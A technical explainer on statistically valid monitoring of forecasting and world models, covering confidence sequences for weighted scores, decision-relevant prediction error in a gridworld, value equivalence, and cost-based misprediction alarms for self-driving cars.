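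The words "for every t" are inside the probability, and *Confidence Horizons* (2026) uses this placement to distinguish a confidence sequence from an ordinary confidence interval. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time at a step chosen in advance. An operator who checks the interval after every step, and stops when the result is alarming, has many more chances to be misled. Choe and Ramdas simulated two equally good forecasters and applied two standard tests after every step. Each test should have wrongly favored the first forecaster in at most 5% of runs, but one exceeded that rate after about 100 steps and the other after about 1,000.

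### The proof

Let Y_i be the weighted score at step i, which is the state weight times the score (adjusted for any outcome weights). Let μ_i be its expected value given everything that happened before step i. The proof has to bound the sum of the differences Y_i − μ_i.

If the state weight α is known before the outcome, the expected value of α × score is α × the expected score, so each surprise is zero on average. An outcome weight β also satisfies this condition, because the user fixes the whole table of weights in advance and the outcome only selects an entry.

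Boundedness comes in through an inequality. Let c be the range of the weighted score, which is 2 for the Brier score if no weight exceeds 1. For any z ≥ −c and any λ from 0 up to 1/c,

exp(λz − ψ(λ)z²) ≤ 1 + λz, where ψ(λ) = (−log(1 − cλ) − cλ) / c²

(All logarithms here are natural.) Now let γ_i be any guess at the score made before the outcome, such as the average so far, and set z = Y_i − γ_i. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the right-hand side is 1 + λ(μ_i − γ_i), which is at most exp(λ(μ_i − γ_i)). Dividing both sides by this last quantity gives

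𝔼[exp(λ(Y_i − μ_i) − ψ(λ)(Y_i − γ_i)²)] ≤ 1

L_t is the running product of these factors. Because no factor has an expected value above 1, the expected next value of L_t is never higher than its current value, which makes L_t a supermartingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only games that are fair or worse. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that L_t ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

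Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the surprises. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

Σ(Y_i − μ_i) < [log(1/δ) + ψ(λ)N] / λ, where N = Σ(Y_i − γ_i)²

N is the variance term, one of the three numbers the monitor stores. The limit is a straight line in N, so it usually grows as fast as the number of steps, and an interval based on it would never shrink to zero. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) solve this in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* by "stitching" many lines together. They divide the values of N into stretches, here from 1 to e, from e to e² and so on, and use the best line for each. The stretch that starts at e^k gets a share 6/(π²(k + 1)²) of the error probability, and the shares add up to 1. A smooth curve above the resulting segments grows only slightly faster than the square root of N.

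The same argument with the signs reversed limits the surprises from below, so each side gets δ/2. Finally, the monitor divides the sum and its limit by the weighted time T, which turns the limit on the sum into a limit on a weighted average without changing the probability that it holds.

### The interval and three corrections

The resulting half-width is

ε = [√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·c²·g²) + 1.33·c·g] / T

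g = 2 log(π(1 + log N)/√6) + log(2/δ)

where the monitor sets N to 1 if it is smaller. Henzinger and colleagues print log N where this formula has 1 + log N. Their version is undefined at N = 1, because it takes the logarithm of zero, and every run starts at N = 1. With δ = 0.05, it also makes g negative until N reaches about 1.13. The slip probably comes from using k instead of k + 1 in the shares of the error probability. The general formula of Howard and colleagues gives 1 + log N.

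The correction is small for larger N. The table uses the Brier score, an error probability of 0.05 and weights of at most 1. The loan example reaches the weighted time in the second row after about 1,000 steps, because only three steps in ten count. The values of N are assumptions, at roughly 0.1 per counted step.

| Run | N | Half-width, corrected | Half-width, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, unweighted | 100 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
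| Weighted time of 305 | 30 | 0.156 | 0.147 |

The other two corrections concern the weighted monitor's pseudocode. The line that updates the running average lacks a pair of brackets and contains the slip mentioned earlier, which makes every step with weight zero shrink the average. In the loan example, the true chain's weighted score is 0.432, but the pseudocode's average would settle near 0.13 because it divides the total score by the number of steps instead of by the weighted time. After 1,000 steps its interval would be about 0.13 ± 0.20, which excludes the true value, so the theorem does not hold for this update. The interval in the published run does contain the true chain's score, which suggests that the program used the right formula.

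The update of N has a milder fault. It compares the weighted score with the plain average, so a step with weight zero adds F̂² to N although the monitor has measured nothing. The intervals remain valid, because the proof holds for any guess γ made in advance, but they are wider than necessary. For a correct model of the bank, N would be about 165 after 1,000 steps instead of 35, and the half-width about 0.25 instead of 0.16. Using α × F̂ as the guess fixes this.

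### How much an interval of this width can show

Suppose the bank's model is wrong by 0.2 about group A's grant rate. This error raises the weighted score by 0.064, well below the interval's half-width of 0.156. The monitor would need about 1,000 applicants, or 3,300 steps, to narrow its interval enough to distinguish this model from the true chain.

Allowing monitoring to stop at any time also widens the interval. An ordinary 95% interval for the first row of the table would have a half-width of about 0.02, less than a third of 0.065. Even if the scores never varied, the corrected formula would give a half-width of 22.6/T. Since the Brier score runs only from 0 to 2, the interval is uninformative until T exceeds 11.

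Some of this width is avoidable. The quantity g grows with N, whose minimum is 1. Howard and colleagues let the user replace this minimum with another value m, chosen in advance, which changes log N to log(N/m). With m = 100, the half-width in the first row falls from 0.065 to 0.043, but the interval is slightly wider early on. After 100 steps with N = 10, it would be 0.43 instead of 0.39. Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched formula only where a simple closed form is vital, and their numerical alternatives are usually tighter in practice.

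Small differences still take a long time to establish. Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. Their interval consistently favoured the betting odds only after about 10,000 games.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the run so far, so a pump that matches its model for a year and then develops a fault doesn't contradict it. The operator can say something about next year only by adding an assumption, such as that the pump's transition probabilities stay the same. Even then, only the expected score within each state carries over. The average over several states would still change if the pump moved to a hotter building.

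The score also leaves out states the system has not visited yet, as with group B in the loan example. A longer run through the same states would narrow the interval without covering the missing ones. In the six-state chain, the interval could be narrow and correct before the system ever reached s6, where the model's fatal error lies.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the weights are appropriate. It holds for both the auditor's weights and the treasurer's, and the auditor's monitor can be right about its own weighted average while the treasurer's budget is far off.

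An average can also hide a pattern. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is much worse than a rival from Monday to Saturday and slightly better on Sundays. Some methods test the hypothesis that the rival is at least as good at every step. With enough data, they would correctly reject it, but the rejection would not show when the rival falls short or that the rival is better overall. A monitor that gives Sundays a weight of 1 and other days a weight of 0 measures the Sunday difference directly.

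### Choosing weights after seeing the errors

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a system leaves a safe set on 10% of visits to some state. Its expected Brier score there is 0.18. After seeing the outcomes, an analyst gives a weight of 1 to the visits that ended in an exit and 0 to the rest. Every counted score is then 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. As the record grows, the interval narrows around 1.62, even though the expected score on those visits was 0.18. The first step of the proof fails because the weight depends on the outcome, so the surprises no longer average zero.

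A subtler version arises when the weights are tied to states but the analyst picks the state after seeing the scores. If an analyst looks through 100 states and reports the one with the worst score, that state will often be the worst because of bad luck. Even if each state's interval has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, if the errors are independent.

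The theorem lets weights depend on anything that happened earlier in the run. After an accident at step 500, an operator may therefore raise the weight of the state involved from step 501 onwards, but the first 500 steps have to keep their old weights. The operator also has to set the largest possible weight at the start, because it determines the range c, although Choe and Ramdas extend their own method to ranges that change during the run.

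Weights may also depend on the forecasts. Choe and Ramdas mention a comparison of extreme rainfall forecasts that counts only the days on which at least one forecaster gave a probability of 50% or more. The resulting interval is valid, but a forecaster can influence which cases enter the test, as Taggart's rainfall example showed, and the theorem does not protect against that.

### Running several weightings at once

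An operator who doesn't know which weighting will matter can choose K weightings in advance and run a monitor for each at error probability δ/K. The chance that any monitor is ever wrong is then at most δ, the sum of their separate error probabilities. The monitors don't have to be independent for this bound to hold, so they can share the same data. The operator can look at all the results and report the worst.

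The cost is low because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm, and g grows by log K:

| Number of weightings | Half-width, 1,000 steps, N = 100 | Half-width, weighted time 305, N = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 0.106 | 0.279 |

Using a hundred weightings makes the first interval about 40% wider. The shares don't have to be equal. A bank could give 0.03 to the fairness audit and 0.01 each to the treasurer's claim and the default forecast.

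For a model with few states, this lets the operator choose state weights after studying the whole run. Each of K monitors counts visits to only one state, again with error probability δ/K. With probability 1 − δ, all K intervals are correct simultaneously, so any weighted average of the states' scores lies within the same weighted average of their intervals. Large models would need monitors for groups of states instead, with the groups fixed in advance.

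This approach cannot make up for missing data. In 1,000 minutes the pump overheats for about ten, so the half-width for the critical state would be at least 2.6, which is more than the full range of the score.

### What a good average allows in a rare state

An unweighted monitor also says something about each state, though often very little. Suppose the average excess score over a run is e, and the system spends a fraction f of its steps in some state. With a proper score, no state can have a negative excess, so good predictions elsewhere cannot offset the error in this one. Its contribution to the average, f times its own excess, is therefore at most e, and

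excess in the state ≤ e / f

The error in that one state reaches the limit when the other states have none. This happens with the pump's model B, whose average excess of 0.0072 comes from an excess of 0.72 in 1% of the steps. The average alone therefore cannot give a tighter limit.

If there are two possible outcomes, an error of d in the probability gives an excess Brier score of 2d², so d is at most √(e/(2f)). An average excess of 0.01, which might look excellent, allows the following:

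| Share of steps in the state | Largest possible excess there | Largest possible error in a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In a state that takes up 0.5% of the steps or less, the model can be completely wrong.

In practice the monitor provides only an upper limit on e, and the width of the interval weakens the guarantee further. Even if the operator knew what score a perfect forecast would get, a perfect model would typically have an upper limit on its excess of about 0.065 after 1,000 steps with N = 100. Dividing by f gives more than 2 for any state that takes up less than about 3% of the steps, so the monitor guarantees nothing about those states.

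Longer runs lower the limit slowly. For a state visited 1% of the time, lowering the limit to 0.02, which corresponds to an error of 0.1, requires the average to be accurate to 0.0002. If N again grows by 0.1 per counted step, that takes about 52 million steps. A monitor that counts only the visits to that state needs about 6,500 visits, or 650,000 steps.

Less extreme weights help in the same way. For a weighted average, f becomes the state's share of the weighted time. A weight of 99 on the pump's critical state raises its share from 1% to 50%, so the limit on the excess there drops from 100 times the plain average to twice the weighted average. The routine state's share falls from 99% to 50%, so its limit loosens from about 1.01 times the plain average to twice the weighted average.

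## World models with equal total error and different planning success

The weights described so far apply to whole states or whole transitions. But a forecast often has many parts, and a decision may depend on only a few of them. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, compared two models whose total prediction errors differed by 1%. An agent planning with the first model reached its goal in 97% of attempts, and one planning with the second did so in 37%.

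### How a planner uses a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Unlike the models in earlier sections, it bases its forecast on the chosen action as well as the current state. To compare actions before the agent takes any, a planner runs many action sequences through the model, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next, and scores the final state of each sequence. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and observes the real result, and the planner starts again from there.

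Wang and colleagues' test environment is an 8 × 8 grid divided by a wall with one door. The agent has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side within 60 steps. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractors: a colour that stays fixed for the whole attempt, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

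In the main experiment, the planner tries all 256 sequences of four moves. It scores the last predicted state by its optimal value V*, the reward an agent can expect if it acts perfectly from that state on. Each extra step to the goal multiplies the value by 0.99, so neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01. The planner looks up V* using the six relevant numbers, with coordinates rounded to the nearest cell.

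### Weighting the parts of a prediction

The weight of each dimension is the average change in optimal value when that dimension alone is disturbed:

w_j = 𝔼 |V*(s with dimension j changed) − V*(s)|

Wang and colleagues averaged this over 3,000 states and rescaled the weights to sum to one. The agent's coordinates received weights of 0.29 and 0.21, the key's 0.15 and 0.11, the carrying flag 0.15 and the door flag 0.10. All six distractors received exactly zero.

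Decision-relevant prediction error, or DRPE, applies these weights to the squared errors of a simulated run:

DRPE = 𝔼[(1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j (ŝ_{t,j} − s_{t,j})²]

Here s is the true state, ŝ is the predicted state, and H is 10 steps. The model and the real environment receive the same actions, but the model continues from its own predictions. Total error uses the same formula with a weight of 1/12 on every dimension. A cruder version of DRPE gives each relevant dimension a weight of 1/6, and the published figures for the noisy models below match this version.

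Squared error also weights the dimensions implicitly, through their units. All dimensions run from 0 to 1, so a coordinate that is off by one cell has an error of 1/7, while a wrong flag has an error of 1. In the model that succeeded 37% of the time, the two flags account for about 95% of the DRPE with either set of weights.

The formula also has a weakness in random environments, related to the flaw Voelcker and colleagues found in training losses based on a single sample. One distractor jumps to a new random position at every step. The expected squared error per coordinate is 1/12 for a model that always predicts the middle, but 1/6 for a model that correctly treats every position as equally likely and draws one at random. In this gridworld the problem affects only total error, because the relevant dimensions follow fixed rules.

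### Moving error while the total stays the same

Wang and colleagues controlled where the errors fall by adding random noise to each state predicted by the true rules of the grid. They combined eight levels of noise on relevant dimensions with six levels on distractors to make 48 models, and an agent made 300 attempts with each. Two models form a matched pair if their measured total errors agree to within 10%.

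| Noise on relevant dimensions (cells) | Noise on distractors | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The model in the last row has twelve times the total error of the one above it, and an agent plans with it as well as with a perfect model. Across the 77 matched pairs, the difference in DRPE tracks the difference in success with a rank correlation of 0.97. (A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.)

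Small errors on relevant dimensions are harmless too, because the planner rounds coordinates. After four steps, noise of 0.1 cells per step grows to about 0.2 cells, which rarely changes the cell the planner looks up, while noise of 0.35 grows to about 0.7 and often changes it. The success rate is 97% up to a noise level of 0.1, then falls to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3.

The main result covers 55 models, of which 48 are controlled and seven are learned. Across all 55, total error has a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, and DRPE has one of −0.84. Among the 48 controlled models, the correlations are −0.32 and −0.98.

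These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The planner never reads the distractors, so noise on them cannot affect success, and the 48 models have only eight distinct combinations of DRPE and success. The weak correlation for total error depends on how much noise the experimenters added to the distractors. Among the eight models with no added distractor noise, total error gives the same ranking as DRPE. The experiment shows that models with equal total error can produce very different plans, but the correlation of −0.25 does not estimate how misleading total error is for models in general.

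### The same models on another task

In a second task, the fixed colour shows which of two cells is the goal, and entering the other ends the attempt with a penalty. Wang and colleagues compared a model that had noise on the colour with one that had equally strong noise on the flipping bit.

| | Noise on the colour | Noise on the flipping bit |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.310 | 0.333 |
| Success, first task | 97% | 97% |
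| Success, second task | 82% | 97% |
| DRPE, second task | 0.214 | 0 |

With the first model, the agent walked into the penalty cell in 35 of 240 attempts and ran out of time in 8. The models tie on the first task and the one with more total error does better on the second, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of rankings. A new use of the model needs new error weights, as with the bank's auditor and treasurer.

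### Learned models that the weights misjudge

The seven learned models are neural networks that Wang and colleagues trained on a mixture of recorded expert and random moves. Most learned from 20,000 transitions. The variants differ in the amount of training data and in how the training loss weighted errors. The planner looked two moves ahead.

| Training | Success | Total error | DRPE |
|---|---|---|---|
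| Extra weight on key pickups and door transitions | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Equal weights | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Equal weights, 12,000 transitions | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| Equal weights, 4,000 transitions | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |
| Less weight on relevant dimensions | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More weight on relevant dimensions | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant dimensions only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

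The model with the lowest DRPE had the lowest planning success. Both measures rank the seven models in the same order, and both have a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, which is the wrong sign, since models with larger errors tended to do better. Seven models are too few to establish such a trend, but these results don't support using DRPE to choose between learned models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the 4% to drift, in which a network that never learns to predict the distractors feeds its own bad predictions back in and ends up with inputs unlike its training data. But this drift does not appear in the error figures, even though they cover ten steps of such feedback and the planner looks only two steps ahead. The errors may instead lie in moves that the planner considers but the recorded players seldom made, which an average over recorded behaviour would miss.

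A separate case shows that a model can have a low average error and still fail every time. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 purely random moves, which rarely include picking up the key. When the agent picks up the key, the carrying flag should change from 0 to 1, but the network predicts 0.19. The door opens only for a value above 0.5, so the network predicts that every plan through the door will fail, and the agent wanders on the near side until time runs out. The agent never succeeded, even though the network's average error over the six relevant dimensions, calculated from the published profile, is about 0.015. A controlled model with an average of 0.018 succeeded 97% of the time.

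The network's squared error is 0.67 at the moment of pickup, so a monitor that weighted this transition heavily would expose the fault. This is an outcome weight, in the terms used for the safety example. No weighting of dimensions can replace it, because the carrying flag is easy to predict at almost every other step.

Training with extra weight on such events produced the best of the seven models, while extra weight on relevant dimensions made planning much worse. The improvement from event weights is uncertain, because success rose from 75% to 79% with standard errors of 3 and 7 points.

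### Estimating the weights from data

The weights in the gridworld come from an exact solution of the task, which is rarely available. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate them. They learned a model from exploratory data, used it to train a network that approximates the value of each state, and measured how much that value changed when they replaced one dimension of the state with a different sample.

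The estimated weights were close to useless. Between 39% and 42% of the weight went to distractors, and across the six relevant dimensions the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.09 with the true ones. DRPE calculated with these weights had a rank correlation of −0.24 with success, the same as total error. The value network had little to learn from, because rewards in this task are rare and the disturbed states are often unlike any in the data. This is a reason for caution about computing weights from a model's own values, which relies on those values being roughly right.

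Exact weights may not be necessary. On 24 of the controlled models, the crude version with equal weights on the relevant dimensions did as well as the graded weights, with a rank correlation of −0.99 for both. Someone who can list the relevant dimensions could therefore skip the harder estimate. But the list must not include distractors:

| Dimensions counted | Rank correlation with success, 48 models |
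|---|---|
| All six relevant | −0.98 |
| Carrying flag only | −0.98 |
| Six relevant and the colour | −0.45 |
| Six relevant, the colour and the flipping bit | −0.39 |

Leaving out five of the six relevant dimensions does no harm here only because the experimenters added noise to all six together, so the amount of noise can be measured from any one of them. In a learned model, one relevant dimension can be wrong while the others are right, and a measure that leaves it out could miss the fault completely. Adding the colour makes the measure so much worse because the colour's squared error reaches about 2 in one of the harmless models, compared with about 0.015 for each of the agent's coordinates in a model that fails.

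### Value equivalence

The idea that a model can ignore what a planner does not use has a general theory. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that many planners repeat. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, it is

T_π v(s) = 𝔼[reward + γ · v(next state)]

where γ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both.

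Suppose the next state can be good, middling or bad, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the good and bad states each actually have a probability of 50%. A model that predicts the middling state with certainty has an excess Brier score of 1.5, but its expected value of 0.5 is correct, so it is value equivalent for this function. It is no longer value equivalent if the probability of the good state is also needed. That probability is the expected value when the states have values of 1, 0 and 0, and the model gives 0 instead of 0.5. Grimm and colleagues prove that each added policy or function can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until just the true model is left.

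They also prove that training a model to be as accurate as possible can miss a value-equivalent model, even when one is among the models it could have learned. Ordinary training doesn't account for how a model's errors affect the planner. They compared the two kinds of training on navigation, catching a falling object and balancing a pole, using models of limited size. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the size limit was tight.

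The later paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) loosens the requirement, so that a model only has to give each policy its correct long-run value. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when it covers every policy. A model can predict anything for parts of the state that never affect these values, such as the distractors. If a model gives every policy its correct value, its best policy is also the best policy in the real environment.

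The guarantee requires a model that is right about every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state). If the requirement left out the only optimal policy, the model might undervalue it, and the planner would then choose a worse one. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for the gridworld, provided the relevant predictions are right for every state and action that the planner evaluates. A DRPE of 0.011 on recorded moves does not show that they are, so the model that succeeded 4% of the time is consistent with both theorems.

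The 2020 paper suggests that value equivalence helps explain MuZero's success, and the 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss limits how far a model can be from proper value equivalence. But Voelcker and colleagues prove that training with this loss can produce wrong values when the model is stochastic, even if the model is perfect. The loss pulls the values of the sampled and observed states together, although two states that can follow the same situation may have very different correct values.

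### Errors that persist and errors that grow

In the gridworld, it mattered which dimension an error fell on. Two other studies from September 2026 show that how an error behaves over time also matters.

Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, simulated a wheeled robot following a figure-eight path. The robot estimates its position from the turning of its wheels. This estimate gradually drifts, and the robot corrects it when it detects a landmark. In one experiment they fed the controller artificial position errors, all with the same root mean square of 0.30 metres. A rapidly alternating error made the robot stray 0.25 metres from its path, because the controller smoothed much of it out. A lasting displacement made it stray 0.64 metres. A heading error with no position error made it stray 0.29 metres.

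In the gridworld, Wang and colleagues made the noise on relevant dimensions persist from step to step while keeping its size at 0.35 cells. As persistence increased, success fell from 33% to 29%, then rose to 51% when the noise was very persistent. The planner replans from the true state after every move, which may limit the damage from a lasting error.

Raghavan and Singh then compared two offline tests of six position estimators under 24 sensing conditions. The first test replayed a recorded drive, including landmarks, and measured the position error. The second withheld the landmarks and measured the error after 20 steps. The robot's actual tracking error had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the replay error and 0.77 with the 20-step error. Choosing by the replay error missed the best estimator in 5 of the 24 conditions, compared with 18 for the 20-step error. The robot normally sees landmarks,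 so the second test measures performance in a situation the robot seldom faces. With a different controller, the advantage of replay was less clear. The replay error still had the higher correlation, but choosing by it missed the best estimator in 18 conditions, compared with 15 for the 20-step error.

A planner's predictions, by contrast, are not corrected until the agent acts, so errors can build up. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, write the error after several steps as a sum of the errors made at each step, each transformed by all the later steps. Suppose one model makes an error of 1 at every step and enlarges earlier errors by 20%, while another makes an error of 2 but leaves earlier errors unchanged. If all the errors point the same way, the first model has the smaller accumulated error after 5 steps (7.4 against 10) but a much larger one after 20 (187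 against 40).

Their own model, SALT, restricts how the next state can depend on the current one, so that the growth of an error depends only on the actions. They compared it with LeWorldModel, which predicts compressed versions of camera images, on four simulated tasks. SALT's one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times as large as LeWorldModel's, but its average success rate was 92.7%, compared with 82.7% for LeWorldModel. The restriction is only part of the reason, because SALT was also trained on sequences of its own predictions, and without that training it reached 84.4%. The largest gain, from 67% to 94%, came in moving a cube with a robot arm, where the two models had similar errors over much of the tested horizon.

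Lower one-step error also did not mean better planning within a single family of models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of LeWorldModel on a navigation task, and the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at long-range planning. The versions also differed in how much of the past they could use, which may explain the result.

### Errors that change which plan looks best

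A planner only compares plans, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change its choice. Suppose three plans cost $1, $2 and $3. If a model predicts $11, $12 and $13, every prediction is off by $10, but the planner still picks the best plan. It would pick the second-best plan using a model that predicts $2.10, $2 and $3, even though only the first prediction is wrong.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (October 2026), Min, Li and colleagues split the squared error of predicted outcomes into a shared part, common to all plans from the same starting point, and a part that differs between plans. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. They then corrected one part at a time using the true outcomes. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the smaller part gave a better ranking of the plans than correcting the larger one. In a separate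 test of LeWorldModel, however, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. They also retrained LeWorldModel with objectives aimed at these errors, but could not confirm that this improved planning.

An error shared by the predicted outcomes can still change the order of their costs, because cost depends on the distance to the goal. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, therefore work with the costs themselves. They shift and rescale the predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible, which cannot change the planner's choice, and call the remaining error the decision-relevant residual. The chosen plan's cost exceeds the best plan's cost by at most twice this residual. For the predictions of 2.1, 2 and 3, the residual is 0.55, so the limit is 1.1, and the actual loss is 1.

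They continued training 18 combinations of model, task and training method and checked whether the planner's choices improved. The reduction in the residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error. Squared error fell by 23% in two of the combinations, but one closed 57% of the gap between the planner's choices and choices made with perfect foresight, while the other closed 8%.

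This measure does not require a list of relevant dimensions, so it avoids the step that failed in the gridworld. It does require the true cost of every candidate plan, which Lu and colleagues obtained by running 128 plans from each starting point in a simulator. A monitor on a working robot records the outcome of only the plan the robot carried out, so it cannot calculate the residual from those observations alone.

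## Detecting the mispredictions that endanger a self-driving car

A monitor can compare how well the chosen plan was expected to perform with how well it did perform, even without knowing how the rejected plans would have turned out. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) bases an alarm for self-driving cars on this comparison.

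### From a prediction to a plan

Many self-driving systems work in three stages, which *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) lists as perception, prediction and planning. Perception locates the cars, cyclists and pedestrians nearby. A trajectory predictor forecasts where each will go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths. The planner gives each candidate path for its own car a penalty score and picks the path with the lowest score.

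In the system that Farid and colleagues tested, the planner compares 3,375 candidate paths, each two seconds long. Each path's cost is the sum of seven terms, including time to collision, closeness to other road users, distance from the intended route and passenger comfort.

Researchers usually evaluate the predictor on its own, by its displacement error. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines the average displacement error as the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all time steps. The final displacement error is that distance at the last step.

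Suppose the predictor forecasts that a car in the next lane will keep straight, but the car moves sideways by 1, 2 and then 3 metres. The average displacement error is 2 metres whichever way the car turns. Farid and colleagues want an alarm only if it turns into the self-driving car's lane, where the two may collide. If it turns away, the self-driving car has more room than predicted.

The predictor can also forecast that a car will cut in when it doesn't. Nobody gets hurt, but the self-driving car may brake or swerve unnecessarily. Farid and colleagues don't count this as a failure, but the later regret metric can.

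### An alarm on the planning cost

The detector works in four steps:

1. In each planning cycle, it takes M possible futures for each nearby road user from the predictor.
2. For each future and each coming time step, it takes the cost that the chosen plan would have, and sorts the M costs.
3. When that time step arrives, it computes the observed cost from where everyone is.
4. It raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as the (n + 1)th largest of the sampled costs, and reports which road user was responsible.

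With n = 0, the observed cost must match or exceed every sampled cost. The planner needs the sampled futures and their costs anyway, so the detector adds less than 0.1 milliseconds.

The cost function plays a similar role to the weights in the earlier examples, but it also keeps the direction of an error. A car that unexpectedly cuts in raises the observed cost above the sampled costs, while one that unexpectedly turns away lowers it.

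The detector responds only to prediction failures. If the predictor correctly forecasts a dangerous cut-in, its samples already include the high cost, so the detector raises no alarm. The observed cost also depends on perception, so a pedestrian the sensors miss affects neither the predicted nor the observed cost.

### Two error bounds that add up to one

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top fraction p of the predicted distribution. The detector has only M samples from that distribution, so its estimate of where the top fraction begins can be wrong.

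A false alarm requires the observed cost to be below the true cutoff but at or above the (n + 1)th largest sample. That sample must then lie below the cutoff too, so at most n of the M samples can be in the top share. Each sample lands there with probability p, which gives

false-alarm probability ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^{M−i}

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. A miss requires the opposite: the observed cost is in the top share but below the (n + 1)th largest sample, so at least n + 1 samples must be in the top share:

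miss probability ≤ Σ_{i=n+1}^{M} C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^{M−i}

If p = 0.05 and the alarm goes off at or above the largest of 59 samples, the false-alarm bound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 samples, it would be just over 5%. The bound on misses is the remaining 95.2%, which guarantees almost nothing.

| Alarm threshold, 59 samples | False-alarm bound | Miss bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled cost | 4.8% | 95.2% |
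| Third largest | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| Seventh largest | 97.3% | 2.7% |

The two bounds add up to 1, because the number of samples in the top share is either at most n or at least n + 1. A designer can therefore make either bound small, but not both.

Both bounds describe the worst case, in which the observed cost is right at the cutoff. No detector working from samples can reliably distinguish costs just below the cutoff from costs just above it. Errors are much rarer away from the cutoff. With the threshold at the seventh largest sample, the detector raises a false alarm only 0.4% of the time when 25% of the predicted distribution exceeds the observed cost, and it almost never misses a cost that only 1% of the distribution exceeds.

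### The test on labelled driving

Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving in which simulated road users can react to the self-driving car. The scenarios contained 2,568 prediction horizons, the short periods that each set of forecasts covers. They labelled each horizon by looking at plots of the predicted and actual paths, without using the planning costs, and marked 3.5% as containing a misprediction that mattered.

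They compared the detectors by the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold varies. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous horizon gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show each detector at its best threshold.

| What the alarm is based on | Area under the curve | False alarms | Misses |
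|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the observed cost (Farid and colleagues) | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Test for rising cost, some time steps | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Test for rising cost, all time steps | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Whether a hostile driver could force a collision | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the observed path | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

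The likelihood alarm sounds whenever a road user does something the predictor had given a low probability, in any direction, and it did much worse than the rest. Most of the improvement comes from using the planning cost at all, since two older statistical tests applied to the same costs reached 0.932 and 0.912.

Even the best detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones. About 90 of the 2,568 horizons were dangerous. At the rates in the table, the detector would catch about 83 of them and raise about 208 false alarms. The likelihood alarm would catch 68 and raise more than 1,100 false alarms.

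A second test used recordings of human drivers, which contained 3,890 horizons and no collisions. The likelihood alarm flagged 58.5% of the horizons, and the cost detector flagged about 6%. In one horizon that the cost detector flagged, the predictor forecast that a pedestrian at a crossing would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the car.

### Why the detector missed more than its bound allowed

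Because the bounds need no data, a designer can set the threshold before any test drive. Farid and colleagues set two thresholds this way, both with p = 0.05. The version with a 5% bound on false alarms had a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, but the version with a 5% bound on misses missed 13.9% of the labelled failures.

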